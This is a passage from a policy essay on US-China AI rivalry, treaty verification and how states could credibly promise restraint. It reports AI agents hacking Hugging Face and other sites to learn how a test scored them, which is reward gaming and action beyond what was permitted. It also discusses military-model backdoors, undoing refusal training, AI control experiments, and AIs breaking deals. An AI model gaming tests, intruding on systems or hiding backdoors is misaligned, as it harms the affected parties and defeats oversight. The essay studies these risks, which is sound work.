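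The model would also need to know both sides' war plans, and governments would have as much reason to hide these from it as Japan had to hide its plans from Russia in 1904. And if the forecast showed that one country was about to fall far behind, that country would have more reason to attack.

### Inspectors that can forget

An AI inspector might reduce the risk that inspections expose secrets. Two governments could agree on a model, install it in a data centre with full access to the records, and let it send out only "compliant" or "not compliant" at a fixed time each week. A year of these answers would contain at most 52 bits of information, about enough to encode one 11-letter word. The host could then erase the model, whereas a human inspector would remember the algorithms they had seen.

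The host would have to make sure the inspector had no other way to send messages. The other government would have to make sure the records were real, which brings back the problems of monitoring compute. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, verification also can't create a shared interest in restraint, and detection might come too late to be useful.

### Weapons that refuse orders

Shulman's proposal for military AI grew out of a domestic problem. A president who wants to overthrow a democracy today needs soldiers to obey him, and many might refuse. If robots replaced the soldiers and all obeyed the same general, this protection would disappear. Shulman therefore wants military AI to reject illegal orders and to resist illegal reprogramming, since a plotter could otherwise reprogram it to obey.

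Opposing political parties would write the AI's principles together, examine how it behaved in hypothetical constitutional crises, and approve it only by a large supermajority. If several countries develop an AI under a treaty, Shulman wants them to be able to check that it would not betray the joint project on behalf of any one of them.

*Law-Following AI* similarly argues that AI agents in government should rigorously obey core parts of domestic constitutional and criminal law. Treaty compliance is harder to build into AI agents, because the United States and China have no court that both accept as the final judge of a treaty's meaning. Their engineers would have to settle many disputed cases in advance, such as whether a cyberattack on a power station counts as an armed attack.

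A refusal doesn't have to be certain to prevent a war. In the bargaining model, with the cost of war set at 1 for each side, a declining state attacked if it thought its rival had more than about a 44 per cent chance of gaining a complete advantage. Suppose the rival will definitely get superintelligence, but the system may refuse to be used for conquest, which would leave the two states evenly matched. The declining state then holds back if it is at least 56 per cent confident that the system will refuse.

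That figure is based on valuing the worst outcome of peace at zero. If leaders valued being conquered at −20, on a scale where everything in dispute is worth 10, they would need to be about 90 per cent confident.

### Programs that read each other's code

Governments might also let AI systems make some decisions for them. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* suggests that AI systems would avoid common failures of human diplomacy if they could commit themselves much more firmly than people can. The mathematical version of this idea is program equilibrium, a term the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004. Each player hands its decision to a program, and each program reads the other's code before it chooses.

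In the RAND prisoner's dilemma with a shared cost of 10, the countries play only once, and both accelerate even though they would both do better if both held back. Suppose each country instead submits this program: "If the rival's program is identical to this one, hold back. Otherwise, accelerate." The table shows what one country gets if its rival submits that program.

| Program this country submits | Result | Payoff to this country |
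|---|---|---|
| The same program | Both hold back | 60 |
| Always accelerate | Both accelerate | 50 |
| Always hold back | Only the rival accelerates | 26 |

Neither country can gain by switching to a different program, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium even in a single round. Unlike in the ordinary game, a country's choice can affect what its rival does at the same moment, because the rival's program reads that choice in the code. Mutual racing is still an equilibrium, since nothing a country submits will stop a rival whose program always accelerates.

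Requiring identical programs is fragile, because a single differing character would start a race. A more tolerant program holds back if it can prove that the rival's program will hold back against it. When two such programs face each other, Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that both will find the proof if they have enough computing time, even though each one's choice depends on the other's.

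The theory assumes that the code a country shows is the code that will make the decision, and that others can work out from it what the system will do. Today's neural networks don't meet either condition. A network consists mostly of billions of numbers adjusted during training, and nobody can read them as instructions or use them to prove how the system will behave in a crisis. Two governments could confirm that they were running identical copies, but copies that receive different information may act differently, and either country's leader could overrule its copy.

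Partial transparency would be enough if the stakes were modest. Suppose a country can submit a program that always accelerates, disguised as the cooperative one, and the disguise works with probability q. Its expected payoff is then 50 + 24q, which is more than the 60 it gets from restraint if q is above 42 per cent. To make restraint the better choice, its rival therefore has to see through the disguise at least 58 per cent of the time. Code-reading has to be more reliable when the stakes are higher. If getting AGI first gave a decisive advantage worth 1,000 instead of 100, the rival would have to see through the disguise about 97 per cent of the time.

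### Building the successor together

Two countries could try to prevent the shift in power by building a system together. Both would contribute chips and researchers, agree on how to divide the gains, and give up any system of their own that was more capable than the joint one. Suppose each starts with an output of 10, and the joint system raises their combined output to 200. An even split gives each country 100, so both are ten times richer and neither has gained on the other.

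A country that expected to win the race might not accept an even split. If the winner of a race would get 190 and the loser 10, a country with a 70 per cent chance of winning would expect 136 on average. It would want at least 68 per cent of the total output of 200, unless it feared that racing would lead to war or an accident. But that share would make it more than twice as large as its partner, which would bring back part of the problem the joint project was meant to remove.

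The agreement would also have to hold when the AI system invents something new or is replaced by a successor. *Demonstrating Restraint*, by Liam Patell and Oliver Guest, considers building AI that would help design a new system only if that system would keep the same guarantees. They warn that engineers don't know how to make an AI's behaviour last across generations of systems. If engineers succeeded, they might also lose the ability to correct a mistake, or give someone a tool for making bad principles permanent.

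### Other ways to promise restraint

Delaney and Guest have both looked for ways a state could credibly promise not to misuse superintelligence. Delaney hopes to study two that use AI directly. One is lie detection, which might show that leaders intend to keep a treaty. The other is a superintelligence that won't help its own country disempower others.

Lie detection would be most useful against bluffing, since a leader could no longer exaggerate his country's strength or its willingness to fight. It would do less for promises about the future. A president might pass the test and later change her mind once victory looked easy, or lose an election to someone who never took the test. Patell and Guest call this the "type shift" problem.

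They also explain why many ordinary signals of good intentions would fail. Imagine that an aggressive government could gain 100 by dominating its rivals. If it gives up 10 now to look peaceful, and that loss is the same whatever it does later, it still gains 90 overall by attacking once it is strong enough. A peaceful government would give up the 10 too, so rivals couldn't tell the two apart. A promise of peace becomes believable only if the government would lose at least 100 by breaking it. A government that no longer needs other countries is unlikely to lose that much from a damaged reputation.

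Patell and Guest suggest less drastic measures that the United States could begin soon. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI should behave. Congress could require consultation before a first strike and tighten the rules that let presidents keep covert operations secret from most of its members. None of these would stop a determined president, but together they might reassure a rival that was unsure whether the United States wanted to dominate it.

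Their more speculative proposals try to make aggression fail or cost more.

- Escrow would place American chips in a country that the United States doesn't control. American companies could keep using the chips remotely, but the host could destroy them if Washington broke its promise.
- "Active shields" are weapons that can't fire unless an enemy has attacked, or that stop working inside a rival's borders.
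- Automatic degradation would lock or destroy important American assets, such as AI systems, after evidence of an American first strike.

The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 had a rule somewhat like automatic degradation. Once a member reported a serious violation, UN sanctions returned unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. But a false alarm could hurt an AI leader far more than it could have hurt Iran, and the leader's rivals would have a reason to cause one.

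### Backdoors and swapped models

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a secret code sets off. A military model might pass every test for years, then change sides when it receives the code. Testing alone would almost never find it. A code of 20 random letters has about 2 × 10^28 possibilities, and an inspector who tried a million every second for a year would test about 3 × 10^13 of them.

Shulman compared this to commercial software. Russia or China can't buy a copy of Windows and find every flaw that American intelligence might use. Wiblin suggested that both sides could inspect all the training data and repeat the training to see whether they got the same model. Shulman thought this too optimistic, because people have deliberately hidden flaws in open-source software that anyone could read. Complete training records would still help, since they give a cheat more chances to slip up. Engineers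 might also neutralise a backdoor without finding it, for example by retraining the model or having several models vote on each decision.

Interpretability might one day let inspectors expose the mechanism behind a backdoor without having to guess the password. Shulman said in 2024 that it would be very difficult to be sure of the loyalties of another country's AI. In February 2026 Patell and Guest still called reliable refusal an unsolved technical problem and described the tools for verifying AI systems as relatively new.

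Even a perfect inspection would only cover the model that inspectors saw. Patell and Guest note that someone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can cheaply undo much of the training that makes it refuse requests. A government would therefore have to show that it hadn't altered the model since the inspection and had no secret model elsewhere. It could also use the approved model for ordinary science, then use the results to build a weapon that needs no AI to operate.

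### Who controls the machines

A model that refuses to break a treaty still depends on hardware that its government owns. The government could switch it off and use older weapons, or feed it false radar data showing an enemy attack. An enemy might trick an active shield into missing a real attack. Simple limits are harder to defeat, because a missile that shuts down over foreign territory only needs its own location, while one that works only after an enemy attack needs a way to determine who started the war.

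Chips with built-in limits might enforce some rules, but Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the most flexible designs could take several years to develop. Escrow would put chips abroad, out of their owner's control, but a country strong enough to defeat its rival might also be able to seize them, though it would have to attack two places at once and reach the chips before the host could destroy them.

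Leaders may also refuse to give an AI system the right to disobey them. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* describes an American dispute involving Anthropic over limits on the government's use of AI. The questions included whether language models should control lethal autonomous weapons and who decides what "any lawful use" of a model means. A government that resists limits set by its own country's companies would probably resist limits written partly by the Chinese government even more strongly. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would now accept their most demanding proposals, and aren't sure that it should.

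### When the AI has other aims

Two governments could agree on every principle an AI system should follow and still get one that follows none of them. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training a model to keep deals would give it some strange preference related to keeping them. The essay compares this to human evolution, which favoured eating foods that helped people survive but left them with a taste for ice cream. It also argues that a superintelligence would have no practical reason to honour a deal made while it was weak.

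This objection is most serious for the jointly built successor, because no independent system would be strong enough to correct it. Splitting power between two systems may not help if engineers trained both the same way. The objection matters much less for an AI inspector that only reports whether a site complies, since people can check its answers against other evidence and replace it. Governments could therefore use AI to help enforce a treaty long before it would be wise to let AI enforce one alone.

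### Whether the tools would arrive in time

Shulman thinks trust would be fairly easy in a technologically mature world, where every country could train its own advanced AI and ask it for advice. The difficult period comes earlier, when one country is well ahead and its rival can't build an equally good system to check the leader's claims. The leader may also refuse to hand over its model, because the model gives it bargaining power.

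A weaker AI might still learn something by cross-examining a stronger one, since checking an argument is often easier than finding it. The stronger system would have to answer consistently, state its hypotheses before each experiment and let cameras record the results. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried a related method on computer code. Its researchers had GPT-4 write programs containing backdoors, then tested ways of getting useful programs from it without letting any backdoors through. They partly succeeded. Cross-examination might show that a proposed treaty would work as the leader claimed, but it would be much less useful for proving that the leader had no secret data centre.

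Time will be shortest when AI takes over AI research, and Shulman thinks each extra month would help most then. He opposed an early voluntary pause because it would give an advantage to whoever ignored it, and he prefers an international agreement that slows progress once AI is close to automating the research. That agreement could give engineers time to finish the tools for checking AI, but governments would have to verify compliance before those tools were ready.

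States would at first have to rely on inspectors, chip counts and perhaps escrow, in which the leader keeps chips in another country that can switch them off without understanding a neural network. The leader's promise might only have to hold until its rival caught up. But the leader would have to send the chips abroad before its AI made it strong enough to take them back.

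## What the United States and China have done so far

By the end of November 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold talks about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. That month, the United States also tightened its controls on chips, and China threatened to retaliate. The two countries are a long way from putting chips in escrow or building AI together.

Competing while talking is consistent with more than one of the race models. Talks achieve nothing in the one-round prisoner's dilemma, but they could help in the coordination game, where restraint depends on trust. What the two governments have been willing to sell, buy and promise is better evidence of how they see the race.

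### How far behind China is

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that President Trump claimed in September 2026 that the United States led in AI by a year or more. Anthropic's estimate that rivals would need 6 to 18 months to match its Mythos model suggests a similar lag, though it covers American rivals too. The gap in chipmaking is probably wider. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), thought China was "probably many years behind".

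All three estimates come from people with something to defend or sell. Asia Times (2026) reports that some Chinese commentators claimed the reverse in July, arguing that Washington had asked for talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. They cited China's new AI partnerships with 28 countries, which are evidence of diplomatic reach rather than better AI.

Independent figures from 2025 are already old, and they conflict. Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it had identified, and China about 15 per cent. An American official told Congress that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, could make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025. Stanford University's AI Index put private investment in AI in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China, excluding state funding. Yet the same index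 found Chinese models almost level with American ones on several well-known tests.

A country can be many years behind in chips but much closer in models because its developers don't rely only on chips made at home. They can buy older American chips or rent newer ones abroad, as Tencent did in Japan. They can also train their models on the answers of American models, a method called distillation. A White House memorandum accused actors based in China of doing this, according to Fudan University (2026).

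The gap in chips would matter more if AI took over AI research, so comparing today's models could understate the American lead. But if better algorithms let small clusters do the same work as large ones, the comparison would be more accurate.

### Chips and minerals

The United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since October 2022, but it has often changed which chips the restrictions cover. In December 2025 the chipmaker AMD had licences to sell China some of its MI308 chips and was ready to pay the American government 15 per cent on them, according to Pakistan Today's *Chinese vice premier holds call with US treasury secretary, trade representative* (2025). Nvidia was lobbying for permission to sell its H200. By November 2026 Chinese companies could buy the H200 under licence, but nothing more advanced.

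A government that expected the race to end in one side's domination would be unlikely to sell its rival powerful chips in return for a share of the price. A rival that expected the same would be unlikely to turn them down, yet Bessent said China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chip industry. If he is right, Beijing is accepting slower progress now to depend less on the United States later, which makes much more sense if the competition will last for decades than if it will be over in two years. But Chinese companies may also order few H200s because they can rent better chips abroad.

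The United States moved to close that route on 16 November. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* describes a rule that requires licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for US-based companies. The list does not include Japan, where Tencent rents its chips. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen.

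Trump had reportedly put off tougher limits. He also suggested that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. That would resemble Stafford and Trager's pact, except that China has not promised to stop competing in return.

China can retaliate mainly through its control of minerals. It had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire in late November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. China could also bring back its controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets and many electronic parts. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, advised Beijing not to, since that would destroy a trade truce that runs until 10 January 2027.

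This dependence restrains both governments, because each can quickly hurt the other's industry. But both are trying to escape it. China is building its own chips, and Bessent says the United States wants to "de-risk" its trade with China without ending it. If either succeeded first, it would have less to lose from breaking the truce. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) argues that Beijing used the summit in May partly to buy time and head off new export controls. The current calm may therefore reflect China's needs more than a lasting policy of restraint.

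### What each government is racing for

There is fairly good evidence that Beijing cares more about using AI throughout its economy than about reaching superintelligence first. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets for AI devices and agents to be used across more than 70 per cent of the relevant market by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. The 28 partnerships and the shortage of H200 orders fit this priority, as does Mazarr's observation that Chinese experts mostly seem to expect a gradual competition.

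However, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that his company was working towards superintelligence. A government could also put adoption first because it lacks the chips for anything else, then change its priorities once it had them. The power stations and data centres it built for ordinary AI would be useful in a later race.

If Beijing sees AI as a gradual technology, it has less reason to attack an American project. It also has less reason to accept strict limits on its own companies, because it would be giving up economic growth to prevent something it doesn't expect.

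American officials talk more openly about winning. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States was proud to lead the world in superintelligence. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. But the word "superintelligence" is poor evidence of American aims. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), Trump's administration uses it for all AI because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake.

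The American and Chinese militaries both want to make decisions faster. American forces used AI to help select targets in the war with Iran. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's military hopes to gain an advantage by acting sooner than its opponents. Militaries can pursue faster decisions with today's AI, so this aim doesn't show that either government expects superintelligence soon.

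### Three summits and a warning channel

Official talks about AI began before Trump's second term. In November 2023 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi agreed to start a dialogue, and their officials held the first round in May 2024, according to Fudan University. In November 2024 the two presidents affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. That statement was narrow and came without inspections, but it was clear about which decision it covered.

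Trump and Xi agreed to new talks on AI in Beijing in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that their officials held a first round in September as part of trade negotiations. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led that round. The choice of economic officials suggests that both governments see AI partly as a trade matter, although both men also handle much of the wider relationship.

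Later that month, when Xi visited Washington, the presidents agreed to set up a channel for warnings about AI incidents. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The two governments describe the results differently.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| The talks | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits | An "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits |
| The warning channel | For super intelligence incidents | For AI incidents |
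| Military AI | No major military operation without a human involved | AI in general should always stay under human control |

The difference in names seems harmless. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording but did not adopt it. The difference over military AI is more serious. The American version comes from a television interview Bessent gave on 20 November, and no written statement from the summit includes it, as VOA notes. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi on keeping AI under human control but doesn't mention weapons.

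Bessent also gave two different standards. He said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". A Ukrainian drone that finds its own target after a soldier launches it might break the first rule but not the second. Udinmwen (2026) noted a week later, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither government had explained how the pledge would work. Even a clear rule would be hard to verify, for the reasons Vaynman and Volpe give. It might also change little in practice. Liao expects commanders under pressure to rely on AI's advice unless governments first define which decisions must stay with people.

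The White House had promised another exchange on AI by November. The Korea Times took this to mean the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen, where Xi called for more communication about AI risks. Officials also planned a separate round for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a 21 November report by Taiwan's 聯合新聞網. None of these accounts establishes that the officials met that day or agreed on anything, so the known results from November are Xi's general call for cooperation and Bessent's description of a military pledge.

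The relationship also depends heavily on Trump and Xi personally. Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem as long as they were both in charge, but Trump has two years left in office. His successor might not feel bound by an unwritten understanding.

### When an accident looks like an attack

AI agents have broken into computer systems without anyone ordering them to. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, a research organisation that tests AI, found that about 700 agents took part, apparently to learn how the test scored them. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that OpenAI later acknowledged its agents had hacked into other websites, including an Australian government data portal.

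Australia is an American ally, and its government could ask OpenAI what had happened. Suppose instead that the agents had entered the network of a Chinese power company. Its engineers would see hundreds of coordinated intruders using American computers, and they could not tell from the data traffic alone whether an American agency was behind the intrusion. Governments seek hidden access to power grids so they can shut them down later. During a crisis over Taiwan, Chinese officials might therefore take the intrusion as preparation for war and break into American networks in response. If OpenAI had not yet noticed what its agents were doing, American officials would think China had attacked first.

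The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, says it is unclear how either government could assure the other that such an intrusion was not deliberate. A warning channel could help, but how much depends on when the warning arrives. For example, suppose officials initially think that one in five intrusions is deliberate. Suppose also that, in half of accidental intrusions, the responsible government sends a warning before the victim notices. An attacker sends a false warning in only a tenth of deliberate intrusions, because it would alert the victim.

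| What the victim's government receives | Chance that the intrusion is deliberate |
|---|---|
| A warning before it notices the intrusion | 5% |
| No warning | 31% |
| No warning, then a denial after it complains | Still 31% |

The victim learns nothing from a denial, because guilty and innocent governments would both send one. Silence makes the intrusion look more suspicious than it would without a channel, because the victim now expects a warning. The channel therefore works only if companies quickly discover what their agents have done and tell their governments. OpenAI would have been too late in the Hugging Face case. The attack ended on 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not trace it to its own agents until 20 July.

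The two governments have also left important details open. An investor quoted by The Straits Times asks whether an "incident" would include a stolen model or a market crash, and who would answer the calls. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements don't explain what would happen after an alert. A line doesn't guarantee an answer. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

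Bessent also expects the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This might prevent more accidents than the channel could explain afterwards. It would also give each government some idea of what the other's laboratories test for, without either handing over a model.

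### Calls to slow down

Some people building AI want it to advance more slowly. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI was beginning to improve itself across the industry. He called for outside evaluators to work within AI companies, for companies to agree on the pace of progress, and for international cooperation. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the pace needed managing.

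In November Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote the MAIM proposal and is now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that he could hardly imagine people keeping control of an AI a thousand times smarter than they are. According to VOA, he said researchers would have to depart from the "default path". Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared his essay and went further, calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

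Trump refused to slow AI development. In September he said he was reluctant to add new safeguards because he wanted to preserve American leadership. At the APEC summit he rejected any "globalist regulation", which he thought would destroy the technology's potential, though he also said people had to watch it and be careful.

His worry about leadership is a serious argument against slowing down alone, and Shulman opposed an early voluntary pause for much the same reason. It is a weaker argument against an agreement that also binds China, as international cooperation would have to. The worry is also hard to reconcile with his claim that the United States is at least a year ahead. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a leader who knows that the runner-up is far behind can be more careful and still win. A president who believed in a long lead could use some of that time to make AI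 safer, unless he expected AI to speed up research so much that he would need the whole lead.

Confidence may also explain why Trump agreed to talks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that Trump's belief in an American lead gives him more freedom to approve them, but that an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Some Chinese commentators instead think Washington is negotiating out of fear. Either motive could lead a government to negotiate, so the talks alone don't show which explanation is right.

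Neither government has yet believed that its rival was close to decisive superiority. Trump says the United States is ahead, and Beijing has not behaved as if it expected to be decisively beaten within a few years. Selling second-best chips and setting up a warning channel are easy choices under those conditions. We can infer little from them about what either leader would do if his intelligence agencies reported that the other side's AI was rapidly improving itself and might soon be able to find his submarines.
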